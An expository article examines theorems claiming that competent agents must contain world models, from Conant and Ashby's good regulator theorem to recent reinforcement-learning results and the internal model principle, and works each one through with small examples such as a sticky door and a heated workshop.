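# Must competent agents contain world models? The theorems and their assumptions

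## What do these theorems say about agents?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A world model is information that could be used to predict how the surroundings will respond to the agent's actions. Since 1970, researchers have published several theorems to the effect that any agent good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them, whether or not its designers put one there. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A newer group, published from 2024 to 2026, concerns the kind of agent produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

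Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment encoded in its behaviour. They concluded that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They were arguing against a well-known position in robotics, set out by Rodney Brooks (1990) in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, that "the world is its own best model". Brooks argued that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. His robots at MIT ran on layers of simple reactions, with no central description of the room they were in.

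Whether the two positions conflict depends on what "well enough", "wide enough" and "encoded" mean, and a small example makes those terms easier to define.

### A robot at a sticky door

A robot stands at a door that sticks. The door has two states, closed and open, and the robot has two actions, push and pull. Pushing the closed door opens it with probability 0.3. Pulling the open door always closes it. Pulling the closed door or pushing the open one changes nothing.

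Each of these chances is a transition probability, written P(s'|s,a), which is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. Here P(open|closed, push) = 0.3. The states, the actions and the full list of transition probabilities make up the environment. For most of the theorems, a world model is an approximation of that list. Richens and colleagues require every entry to be within some error ε of the true value. If a robot's model has 0.25 in place of 0.3, that entry is off by 0.05. Many people use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, found it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and remarked that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

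A history is the record of states and actions so far, such as "closed, push, closed, push, open". A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action. "Push whenever the door is closed" depends only on the current state, while "Push, but give up after five failures" depends on more of the history. Both policies are deterministic, whereas a robot that randomly pushes nine times in ten and pulls otherwise has a stochastic policy. Zhu points out that the history can help even when the robot sees the state perfectly, because in an unfamiliar environment past transitions are evidence about the transition probabilities. For example, forty failed pushes suggest that pushing is unlikely to open the door, which the robot could not learn from the door's current state alone.

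Most of the recent theorems concern goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as an additional input. The same robot can then receive the instruction "open the door" or "open the door, shut it, and open it again" and choose its actions accordingly.

The robot's regret is δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is its chance of achieving a goal and V* is the best chance any policy could have. A robot can have zero regret and still fail often. For example, if the goal is to have the door open after a single push, the robot succeeds only three times in ten, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better.

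Regret becomes informative when the robot has to choose between courses of action. Suppose it also has a lamp that it can set to red or green, with no effect on the door. It succeeds if it sets the lamp to red and the next push fails, or if it sets the lamp to green and the next push opens the door. Red succeeds with probability 0.7 and green with probability 0.3. A robot that chooses red has no regret, and one that chooses green has a regret of 1 − 0.3/0.7, or about 0.57. One that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, for a regret of about 0.29. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines regret through a two-way choice of this kind.

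The robot could also have learned its policy in two ways. In model-based learning, it trains itself to predict the next state. It might count thirty openings in a hundred pushes, estimate the probability of opening at 0.3, and use that estimate to work out what to do for any goal. In model-free learning, it never trains on prediction. It pushes, pulls and sets the lamp, and does more of whatever has led to reward. These labels describe the training, not what the trained system ends up containing. Richens and colleagues' result applies to every agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture or training.

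### The common form

Nearly all of the theorems have the form "if an agent performs *at least this well* on *these tasks* in *this kind of environment*, then *Y* about the agent determines *X* about the environment." The theorist chooses what each of the five italic phrases stands for, and changing any of them gives a different theorem or no theorem.

"Fixes" here refers to what an observer can infer from the policy. Suppose an observer knows that the robot keeps its regret below 0.3 at whichever door it faces, but not whether that door opens with probability 0.3 or 0.6. At the second door green is the better lamp, and showing red gives a regret of 1 − 0.4/0.6, about 0.33. A deterministic robot must therefore show red at the first door and green at the second, so the observer can tell the doors apart from the lamp alone. One wager shows only whether the probability is above or below one half.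 Wagers on how many of n pushes will succeed narrow the range, and the 2025 proof works along these lines. The observer must always know both the policy and that it performs well, because the lamp of a robot of unknown competence is no evidence about the door.

The inference depends on how well the agent is required to perform. If the bound on regret is relaxed from 0.3 to 0.5, the robot may show red at both doors, since a regret of 0.33 at the second is within the bound, and the lamp no longer distinguishes them. A requirement can also be too strict for any realistic agent to meet. Richens and colleagues stated their theorem for agents that keep regret below δ on every goal of up to n ordered sub-goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic agent without memory, unless it is optimal, will break any such bound with δ below 1 on some sufficiently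 deep goal. The paper therefore considers agents that perform well on a limited set of goals, and shows that this performance yields accurate estimates of particular transition probabilities but guarantees nothing about the rest. Nayebi relaxed the requirement differently, by bounding regret only on average over a stated distribution of goals.

If the robot's only goal is to have the door open at the next step, it should push whether the probability of success is 0.3 or 0.9, so we can't infer the probability from its perfect performance. Richens and colleagues proved more generally that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities, even partially, from an agent that is optimal only for next-step goals. Their positive result requires goals of at least two steps.

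Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered an intermediate case, an agent that is optimal for a single long-run reward function, such as one point for every moment the door is open. With two states and two actions, four deterministic policies depend only on the current state. Harwood and colleagues showed that if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each of these policies is best in exactly a quarter of the possible environments. Learning which one is best therefore gives two bits of information about the environment, or n log m bits in the general case of n states and m actions. Two bits constrain the environment's four unknown probabilities, but are far too little information for a model that could predict what the door will do.

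The 2025 theorem covers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. The sticky door qualifies, since the robot can always pull it shut and try again. A door that jammed permanently after its first failure would not qualify, and a wager on ten pushes would make no sense there because the robot could not try again. The theorem also does not cover a robot with a broken camera, because the robot cannot tell whether the door is open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to some agents with incomplete observations and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

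*X and Y.* In the 2025 theorem, X is all the transition probabilities, up to an error, and Y is the policy. In Harwood and colleagues' result, Y is again a policy, but X is only a quantity of information. When the agent cannot see the full state, different hidden environments can produce the same behaviour, so Nayebi changed the conclusion as well as the assumption. His result for that case is that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions.

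Brooks's position looks more like a claim about other tasks than a rival to this form of the theorem. By sensing the world often enough, a robot can detect its current state, but not that a push works three times in ten. A robot that only has to react may never need to know that. The theorems become relevant when the same robot has to choose among long and unfamiliar plans. Brooks also objected specifically to explicit symbolic descriptions of the world, which is a narrower objection than the slogan suggests. As Harwood and colleagues observe, a successful robot could still rely on an implicit model.

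### Sufficient, useful, necessary

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims: that a world model is sufficient for good action, that it is helpful, and that it is necessary.

The claim of sufficiency is the least controversial. An agent with a perfect model can look up the outcome of each action and pick the best, as long as the computation is feasible. Given the door's transition probabilities, the robot can use arithmetic to decide any bet about it. Much of classical control theory consists of such results. For example, an agent that sees only part of the state can act optimally based on its belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. Nayebi stresses that such results show how one can build an optimal controller. They don't show whether another controller could be optimal without the belief.

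How useful a world model is depends on the agent's goals and on how hard the model is to learn. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), models let agents look ahead before they act and learn from fewer trials. But accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a bad model will plan badly. A robot that faces new goals every day gains a lot from the number 0.3, because it can handle each goal without another round of pushing. If its only job is to get the door open, the number is almost useless. Evidence that model-based systems win on some benchmark is evidence about usefulness, and it cannot settle whether a model is necessary.

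A claim of necessity covers every possible agent, including ones nobody has built, so it needs a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. Without conditions, the claim is false. The policy "push whenever the door is closed" is optimal for opening any door that a push can open at all. Each theorem therefore specifies a performance level, a set of tasks and a class of environments. When Richens and colleagues write that a world model is "necessary for general agents", "general" stands for all three conditions.

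Their sense of necessity is also informational. They say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A robot that used a long table to look up the right lamp colour for every wager would satisfy the theorem. An observer could reconstruct the 0.3 from the table, though the robot never calculates with it. Whether such a table counts as a "model" depends on the definition, which the theorem does not settle.

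In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) gave that name to results that derive something about an agent's internal structure from the fact that it performs well. The idea is that evolution, training or a market will tend to favour agents that perform well. These theorems need not describe the selection process, and they typically assume some parts of the agent's structure in order to derive others.

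The 2025 theorem follows that pattern, since it assumes an agent that accepts goals as inputs and derives the world model. Nayebi, who uses Wentworth's term for his own results, adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish two situations if its goals never require it to.

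## What did the good regulator theorem prove?

Conant and Ashby (1970) presented the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that they had changed model-making from optional to compulsory. They also applied the theorem to neuroscience, arguing that a brain that regulates its owner's survival must model its environment, and that the only open question is how efficiently it does so.

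People still cite the theorem for what its title claims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relies on it for the premise that a good decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) disputes an argument that infers machine consciousness from the theorem, but fully accepts that regulation requires internal models. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, found psychologists citing it as a proof about the brain and an advice paper for new robotics students citing it as a proof about optimal policies. The Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* includes a modern commentary on it, Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*.

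The proof takes about a page, and its conclusion is much weaker than the title.

### A workshop with a heater and a fan

Conant and Ashby consider a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z, which is a fixed function of the other two, Z = ψ(R, S). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. In the vocabulary of the sticky door, a value of S is a state and a value of R is an action. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator's policy, which may be stochastic, is p(R|S), the chance of each action in each state.

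For a smaller example, suppose a workshop has a heater and a fan, and each morning the regulator turns on one of them. The result depends on the weather:

| Weather | Share of days | With the heater | With the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1/4 | comfortable | freezing |
| Mild | 1/2 | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | 1/4 | stifling | comfortable |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible outcomes. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for an outcome that always occurs. A regulator that runs the heater every day makes the workshop comfortable on three days in four and stifling on the fourth, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. One that runs the heater on cold days and the fan on hot days keeps the workshop comfortable every day, so the entropy is zero. A regulator is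 optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z).

### The proof

The first step is to show that an optimal regulator never lets the same state lead to different outcomes. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin on cold days to choose between the heater and the fan, and chooses correctly on all other days. The workshop is freezing on one day in eight, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. The entropy falls to 0.34 bits if the regulator uses the heater on three cold days out of four, and to zero if it uses the heater on every cold day.

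The same argument works for any table. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of these outcomes, with p₁ ≥ p₂. If the regulator takes r₁ slightly more often in that state and r₂ slightly less, some probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁. As Δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate log₂[(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)], which is negative because the fraction is below one. The change therefore lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal.

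On mild days, though, both devices make the workshop comfortable. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them on those days still keeps the entropy of the outcome at zero, so it is optimal. Conant and Ashby call this kind of randomness unnecessary complexity. In the second step, they remove it by picking one of the regulator's actions in each state and giving it probability one. This gives a function h from states to actions, and the theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators act according to such a function. The workshop has two such regulators. Both use the heater on cold days and the fan on hot days, but one uses the heater on mild days and the other uses the fan.

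Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

### In what sense is the regulator a model?

Suppose the owner insulates the workshop, and the table changes:

| Weather | With the heater | With the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | warm | comfortable |
| Mild | very warm | comfortable |
| Hot | stifling | comfortable |

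The only policy with zero entropy is now to run the fan every day, so the regulator doesn't need a thermometer or a switch. It is still a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, because the function h assigns "fan" to each of the three kinds of weather.

An observer who watched this fan for a year would learn nothing about the weather from it. In the original workshop, where the weather has an entropy of 1.5 bits, a regulator that runs the heater only on cold days reveals 0.81 bits. But the theorem does not guarantee any particular amount, since it holds even when the amount is zero. Richens and colleagues raise this objection and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. In Thobani's version, a green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees counts as a good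 regulator, and the angle counts as a model of where the hole is.

The theorem also runs in the opposite direction from the 2025 theorem, which lets an observer infer the environment from the policy. Conant and Ashby's function h maps each state of the environment, here the weather, to the agent's action. An observer who knows h can infer the weather from the action only if h assigns a different action to every state. Even then, the observer learns only today's weather, not what the heater or the fan would do to the room. Someone who sees the heater running on every cold day can't tell whether the fan would have left the workshop freezing or merely cool.

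The abstract of the 1970 paper goes further than the title and claims that a regulator that is maximally successful and simple must be "isomorphic" with the system. Two systems are isomorphic if their parts correspond one to one and the correspondence preserves the relations between the parts. A homomorphism preserves relations but may merge several parts into one. For example, a subway map that merges neighbouring stations into zones and keeps the connections between the zones is a homomorphic image of the network. The regulator in the first workshop has two actions for three kinds of weather, so it cannot be isomorphic to the weather. After the proof, Conant and Ashby use the weaker phrase "a homo- or isomorphism". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes the intended notion to be a homomorphism, so that the model behaves like a coarse-grained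 version of the system.

The word "homomorphism" suggests more than the proof delivers. For machines whose states change over time, Conant and Ashby define it as a correspondence in which the successor of a state in the first machine corresponds to the successor of the matching state in the second. But their theorem involves no successor states. There, "homomorphism" means only that the regulator's response to an input is a function of the system's response to the same input, which they write as ρ(i) = h(σ(i)). Even a fan that never turns off satisfies this equation, because h can be constant.

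Conant and Ashby acknowledged that isomorphism can be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definition. They still thought their case was distinctive enough to deserve a theorem. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) repeats the usual criticism that Conant and Ashby's paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim.

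### The assumptions

Entropy measures how consistent the outcomes are, regardless of whether anyone wants them. Suppose the heater in the insulated workshop jams at full power and makes the room stifling in any weather. A regulator that runs it every day produces outcomes with zero entropy, the same perfect score as one that keeps the room comfortable.

Conant and Ashby started from a more natural criterion, a set G of good outcomes that the regulator has to stay within. They also considered the typical size of deviations from a target. They settled on entropy because it applies even when outcomes can be classified but not measured, as with the species of fish in a trawl. Thobani reports a reviewer's defence of this choice, which is that perhaps Conant and Ashby believed that confining the outcome to a narrow range is the hard part and that where the range lies is a matter of preference.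 Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, similarly describes low entropy as often necessary for achieving a goal but not sufficient. For someone who wants 25°C, a thermostat that produces every temperature between −25°C and 75°C equally often has the right average, but one that stays close to 25°C is better.

This defence works for a thermostat with a dial, since the mechanism that holds a room at 30°C can also hold it at 20°C. It doesn't work for the workshop, where a reliable way to make the room stifling doesn't help make it comfortable. The entropy measure also penalises a room that is sometimes cool and sometimes warm, even if the owner is equally happy with both and so doesn't need consistency.

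The theorem doesn't depend on this choice. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) restates it for a regulator that maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The proof is then even shorter. In each state, the regulator takes an action with the highest expected utility, and if several are tied, it always picks the same one. Entropy makes the problem less obvious because one can't treat the states separately. Whether a freezing room on a cold day raises or lowers the entropy depends on how often the room is freezing on other days.

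Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator has full access to the system's state. They write the policy as p(R|S), which lets the regulator respond differently to every state, so it must know exactly which state the system is in. Wentworth points out that they first describe a different problem, in which outside disturbances reach the system and the regulator separately, and then switch to this one in the proof without saying so. After the switch, the regulator receives the state as its input, so it doesn't need a model to reconstruct the state. A device that merely copies its input to its output can then count as a model of a very complicated system.

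If the workshop's thermometer sometimes reads "cold" on a mild day, the regulator may act differently on two days with the same weather, so its action need not be a function of the weather. Harwood proved a version of the theorem for this situation. His version also allows chance to affect the outcome, and it drops the original's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. It shows that if a regulator minimises entropy without needless randomness, its action is a function of what it observes, and it treats two observations alike if they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state. Harwood notes that this function, too, may be constant, and that the result constrains the regulator's behaviour but not its internal structure.

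A household thermostat fits the proof badly for another reason. It responds to the room's temperature, which is the outcome it regulates, whereas the regulator in the proof responds to S and never to the outcome Z. A commenter on Harwood's post objected that this excludes ordinary control systems. Conant and Ashby held that their theorem covers regulation by error correction as long as information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through the system. But they considered it a primitive method, because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They wrote that a cow in an icy wind does better, since its skin senses the cold and its body produces heat before its blood has cooled. *From Maps to Metabolism* uses the thermostat as its example of a regulator that contains a model in the theorem's sense. A thermostat does fit the proof if S is the present temperature and Z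 is the temperature a moment later, but the proof then shows only that a good thermostat's switch position depends on the present temperature.

The theorem applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal. Suppose the regulator in the first workshop runs the fan by mistake on one cold day in a hundred. The entropy of the outcome is then about 0.025 bits, very close to the minimum of zero, but the theorem no longer applies. Conant and Ashby gave no bound on how far a nearly optimal regulator can depart from a function of the state. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for agents with a regret of δ and showed how the error in the recovered model grows with δ.

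Optimality alone doesn't rule out the regulator that tosses a coin on mild days, so Conant and Ashby also require simplicity. They concede in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, though all of these are unnecessarily complex. That concession contradicts the "every" in their title. Virgo and colleagues, who credit earlier blog posts by John Baez (2016) and Wentworth with the same observation, conclude that the theorem doesn't establish the claim in its title, even on its own terms.

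The simplicity requirement is also odd because it excludes only randomness. Thobani doubts that it selects the simplest regulator from a designer's point of view, since a noise-free device can take more work to build than a noisy one. If the description of the state includes the day of the week, a regulator that runs the fan on mild Tuesdays and the heater on all other mild days meets the requirement because it never randomises, while the coin-tosser fails even though it ignores the calendar.

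The theorem doesn't involve dynamics. The regulator acts once, and the outcome follows. Conant and Ashby do allow the probabilities of the states to drift slowly, and then the best function h may drift too, which they describe as a time-varying model. But the proof doesn't require the regulator to predict the drift or anything else. The proof doesn't cover learning either, since it starts from a regulator that is already optimal. That undermines the abstract's claim that the brain "must proceed, in learning, by the formation of a model" of its environment. A brain could find the right function from situations to actions by trial and error, and the theorem would apply equally well.

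### What remains of the theorem

The result is correct. If a regulator can see the state of a system, and the states occur with fixed probabilities, then some function from states to actions does as well as any policy. This isn't true of every decision. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows a fixed rule loses to an opponent who works out the rule, so the best policy is random. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent", but the system doesn't adapt and the regulator sees its state before acting, so the regulator gains nothing by being unpredictable.

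As they point out, this means that someone designing the best regulator only has to search among functions from states to actions. The workshop has eight of these, compared with infinitely many stochastic policies. This is worth knowing for a newcomer, though few specialists would find it surprising. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats results of this type as nearly trivial, and a reply that appears to be Wentworth's endorses that view of the original theorem.

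Wentworth's most generous paraphrase of the theorem is that every optimal regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its action from that. "Equivalent" means only that the two take the same actions, so the fan that never turns off is equivalent to a regulator that measures the weather, simulates the workshop and always chooses to run the fan. To show that the regulator itself contains a model, later authors had to change the problem. Wentworth's revised version requires the regulator to store information before it knows which task it will face, and the internal model principle of control theory requires it to cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly. Virgo and colleagues instead changed the definition of having a model, so that whether a regulator has one depends partly on how an observer interprets it.

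## What must be added before good control requires a model?

The fan that never turns off is an optimal regulator because it has only one job, and running is always the right way to do it. A theorem that regulators must contain models has to assume conditions in which such fixed behavior fails. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* does this by splitting the problem into two stages. The regulator first receives data X about the system's state S and stores some information about X in a memory M. It then loses access to X and learns its task, Y, so it must choose its action using only M and Y.

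### A note for tomorrow's bets

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of sticky door. A stiff door opens on 30% of pushes and a loose door on 60%. A robot pushes an unfamiliar door three times, pulling it shut after each success, and leaves itself a note. The next day the robot has only the note, and someone offers it a bet about which kind of door it pushed. Here S is the kind of door, X is the record of the three pushes, M is the note and Y is the bet.

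If only the first push succeeded, the probability that the door is loose is 0.6 × 0.4² / (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7²), or about 0.40. The probabilities of the possible states given the data, here 0.40 for loose and 0.60 for stiff, make up the posterior distribution, P(S|X). Wentworth's theorem is that if the regulator is optimal and its memory holds no more information than it needs, the memory is equivalent to the posterior.

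Two records can have the same posterior, such as a success on the first push only and a success on the last push only. The expected score of action r in task y is Σ P(s|x) U(r, s, y), summed over the states s, where U is the score for that action in that state and task. This sum depends on the record x only through the posterior P(s|x), so the same action is best for both records in every task. A note that distinguished them would hold information the robot never uses.

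Wentworth assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two records have different posteriors, the best action after one differs from the best action after the other in at least one task. A robot with the same note for both records would act the same way in that task, so its action would be suboptimal after at least one of them. The notes must therefore differ. Together with the previous case, this shows that M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′). The proof also assumes that there is only one best strategy, which Wentworth describes as a simplification that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

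The table shows the robot's best choices for three possible tasks:

| Openings in three pushes | Probability that the door is loose | Guess which kind it is | Win 3 if loose, lose 1 if stiff | Win 1 if loose, lose 3 if stiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | stiff | decline | decline |
| 1 | 0.40 | stiff | accept | decline |
| 2 | 0.70 | loose | accept | decline |
| 3 | 0.89 | loose | accept | accept |

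If the only possible task is to guess the kind of door, the robot needs only two notes, "stiff" and "loose". The posteriors 0.70 and 0.89 then share a note, so you can't tell from the note which one the robot reached. Its memory holds a decision made in advance, much like the fan's. If all three tasks are possible, the four rows require four different strategies, so the robot needs four notes. It can still forget the order of the successes, which reduces eight possible records to four notes.

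The robot's memory must contain the posterior because the tasks vary. The limit on memory only excludes other information. With enough paper, the robot could copy down the whole record, and anyone could still calculate the posterior from it. The robot must also write its notes before it learns the bet, because otherwise it could write down only its answer.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the memory alone doesn't hold the posterior, since very different systems can lead to the same optimal memory. The robot's four notes might read A, B, C and D. The numbers 0.3 and 0.6 shaped its rules for writing the notes and answering the bets, but they don't appear in the notes. The commenter concluded that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, which seems right.

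Other readers wanted to apply the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as X, the trained weights as M and later inputs as Y. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that each architecture would have to be set up carefully to match the theorem's causal structure. One reader doubted that real training data are varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors, and expected a network to store only the distinctions that had mattered to its performance so far. The proof supports only this weaker conclusion, and it also requires exact optimality, which no trained network is likely to reach.

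### Cancelling a steady draught

Control theorists had proved a necessity result in the 1970s without changing the task. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered a controller that must keep some quantity at its target while outside signals disturb it. The system under control, which engineers call the plant, is linear, meaning that doubling every input doubles the response and the effects of separate inputs add up. Suppose the controller eventually removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes in the plant. Francis and Wonham proved that it must use feedback from the regulated quantity and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signals, suitably repeated if it regulates several quantities.

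For a simple case, let x be the number of degrees by which the workshop is above its target temperature, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x + bu + d.

The room drifts back towards the target by itself, and a draught changes its temperature by d degrees per hour. The controller adjusts the heater by u, and each unit of adjustment has an effect of b. In this example, b = 1 and the draught is cold, with d = −6.

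A proportional controller sets u = −kx, in proportion to the present error x. The room settles where dx/dt = 0, at x = d/(1 + bk). With k = 2, the room stays two degrees too cold. A larger k reduces the error but never removes it, because the controller supplies extra heat only when there is an error.

An integral controller adds up the error over time. It sets u = −kx − q, where dq/dt = cx and c is positive. The room's temperature can settle only when q stops changing, which requires x = 0. The first equation then gives q = d/b = −6, so the heater supplies exactly the six degrees per hour that the draught removes. If the heater weakens to b = 0.8, q moves to −7.5 and the error returns to zero. This works for any positive b, k and c, and the controller does not need the value of b or d.

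The model in this controller is the integrator, which stores q. A constant disturbance θ follows the law dθ/dt = 0. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) points out that this law can generate any constant, depending on where θ starts. Once the error is zero, q follows the same law. The integrator therefore contains a model of constant draughts in general, and feedback sets the particular value.

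Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, argues that the copy is necessary. With error feedback, outside signals affect the controller only when there is an error. While regulation is perfect, the controller runs on its own, but it must keep producing the signal that cancels the disturbance. It must therefore be able to generate that signal itself. To cancel a sine wave disturbance, for example, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

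Wonham also states the principle for systems with finitely many states, without assuming linearity. Let α_E give the next state of the outside source, let α_C give the next state of the controller while the error is zero, and let γ assign a controller state to each state of the source. Then

α_C(γ(e)) = γ(α_E(e)).

Advancing the source by one step and then finding the matching controller state gives the same result as finding the matching state first and then advancing the controller. Conant and Ashby's proof lacked this correspondence between successor states. Wonham also proves that if the source's state is detectable through the controller, γ assigns a different controller state to each source state. Without that assumption, the controller has to copy only the detectable part.

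The copy is necessary for good control but not sufficient. Żak (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle*, works through a plant whose target rises by one unit per second. With a single integrator, the output settles two units behind the target. Integrating the error twice supplies the right model, but the loop becomes unstable and the error grows. One can repair Żak's example by using the sum of the single and double integrals, which keeps the model and stabilizes the loop.

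In all these cases the model is of the disturbance or the target, not the plant. The engineer needs to know enough about the workshop to keep the loop stable, but the controller doesn't contain a model of it and couldn't predict how the workshop would respond to an unfamiliar heater setting.

Żak's theorem requires a model of the target signal somewhere in the loop, but sometimes the plant can supply it instead of the controller. Machine Design's *Harmonic cancellation algorithms enable precision motion control* describes a motor-driven stage that moves as a free mass. The mass integrates force into velocity and velocity into position, so a controller without an integrator can bring it to a fixed target. Where a disturbance enters also matters, because a constant pull from gravity or a cable acts before those two integrations and keeps the stage off target until the controller has its own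 integrator.

### Why exactness and robustness matter

Suppose a controller measures the draught and sets u = −d. It has no memory and no integrator, but with b = 1 it cancels the draught perfectly. When the heater weakens to b = 0.8, the workshop settles 1.2 degrees too cold. The robustness requirement excludes this controller, which would otherwise be a counterexample.

Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* gives an even simpler reason for an extra condition. A system whose output is zero whatever its input regulates perfectly but contains no model, much like the fan in the insulated workshop. His *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* replaces robustness with the requirement that the output reflect sudden changes in the input. In the workshop, a draught must be able to disturb the room briefly before the controller removes its effect. This version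 also doesn't require dividing the system into plant and controller.

The requirement of perfect regulation is harder to relax. With k = 59, the proportional controller holds the workshop within a tenth of a degree of its target without an integrator. For any tolerance above zero, some proportional controller meets it in this example, so the internal model principle doesn't apply to controllers that are merely very good. Wonham notes that the drawback of this approach is high gain, meaning a strong response to small errors. That can be a good practical reason to use an integrator, but it doesn't make one necessary.

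Linearity is easier to give up. *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976), also by Francis and Wonham, extended the result to weakly nonlinear systems with constant disturbances. According to Ruffini, however, nonlinear versions generally need further assumptions about the plant's stability and about whether certain equations have solutions, and without them, the linear theorem has no complete counterpart.

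### Regulation as compression

Ruffini's own theorem doesn't require linearity or perfect regulation. He treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic computer programs that exchange outputs for a fixed number of steps, and judges the regulator by the string of the world's outcomes. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros. Ruffini compares x, the outcome string with the regulator on, with y, the outcome string when the regulator's output is always zero. The regulator counts as good if the gap Δ = K(y) − K(x) is positive.

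Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model if it shares information with the world. He measures this by

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

the number of bits one saves by describing the two programs together instead of separately. The shared information can concern the plant, the disturbance or anything else about the world.

The theorem is about an observer who sees x and wonders which pair of programs produced it. The observer starts with a prior that gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. After the observer sees x, any pair that produces it has a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). By the definition of M, the exponent equals K(x) − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R). The world can't be much simpler than y, because running it with the regulator off prints y. Replacing K(W) by K(y), and dropping K(R), which can only lower the probability, gives

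P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where the constant C depends on the programming language. If the gap is 30 bits, a particular pair that shares nothing has a probability of at most C · 2^(−30), and a pair that shares 20 bits has one of at most C · 2^(−10).

The inequality doesn't support Ruffini's conclusion that a large gap makes a small M exponentially unlikely, because it limits the probability of each pair separately, and there may be a great many pairs. For example, suppose a radio plays a fixed, random-looking string of N bits unless it receives a 1, which makes it play zeros. The regulator always sends a 1. The gap is close to N bits, but the regulator's program is very short, and M can't exceed the program's length by more than a constant. Each such radio has a weight of around 2^(−N), in line with the theorem. But there are about 2^N possible radios, so their combined share of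 the probability doesn't shrink as N grows.

Ruffini claims in an appendix that long programs are exponentially unlikely to have produced x, but the argument has a gap. The appendix bounds the number of b-bit programs that print x by a constant times 2^(b − K(x)). Each program has weight 2^(−b), so their combined weight is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). This bound is the same for every b, so it doesn't show that the combined weight decays exponentially with program length.

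Even Ruffini's stronger conclusion would describe only what an observer with a particular prior should believe, and would not be a guarantee about every regulator. Ruffini constructs pairs of worlds and regulators that share almost no information and still produce a very simple string. He also considers worlds that reversibly scramble the regulator's output. In these worlds, a regulator with random output lowers the complexity by Δ bits with probability at most 2^(1 − Δ), so a large reduction is unlikely but possible.

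No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string, so Ruffini suggests compressing the outcomes with the regulator on and off and comparing the file sizes. The muted radio would pass that test easily.

### Three meanings of "model"

| Result | What counts as a model | What it is a model of | Condition that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's repaired theorem | A memory equivalent to the posterior | The system's state, as far as the data reveal it | Later tasks that separate every pair of posteriors |
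| Internal model principle | A part that follows the same law as the outside signals | The disturbance or the target | Exact regulation that survives changes in the plant |
| Algorithmic regulator | Information shared between two programs | Any feature of the world | A large gap in complexity and a prior that favours short programs |

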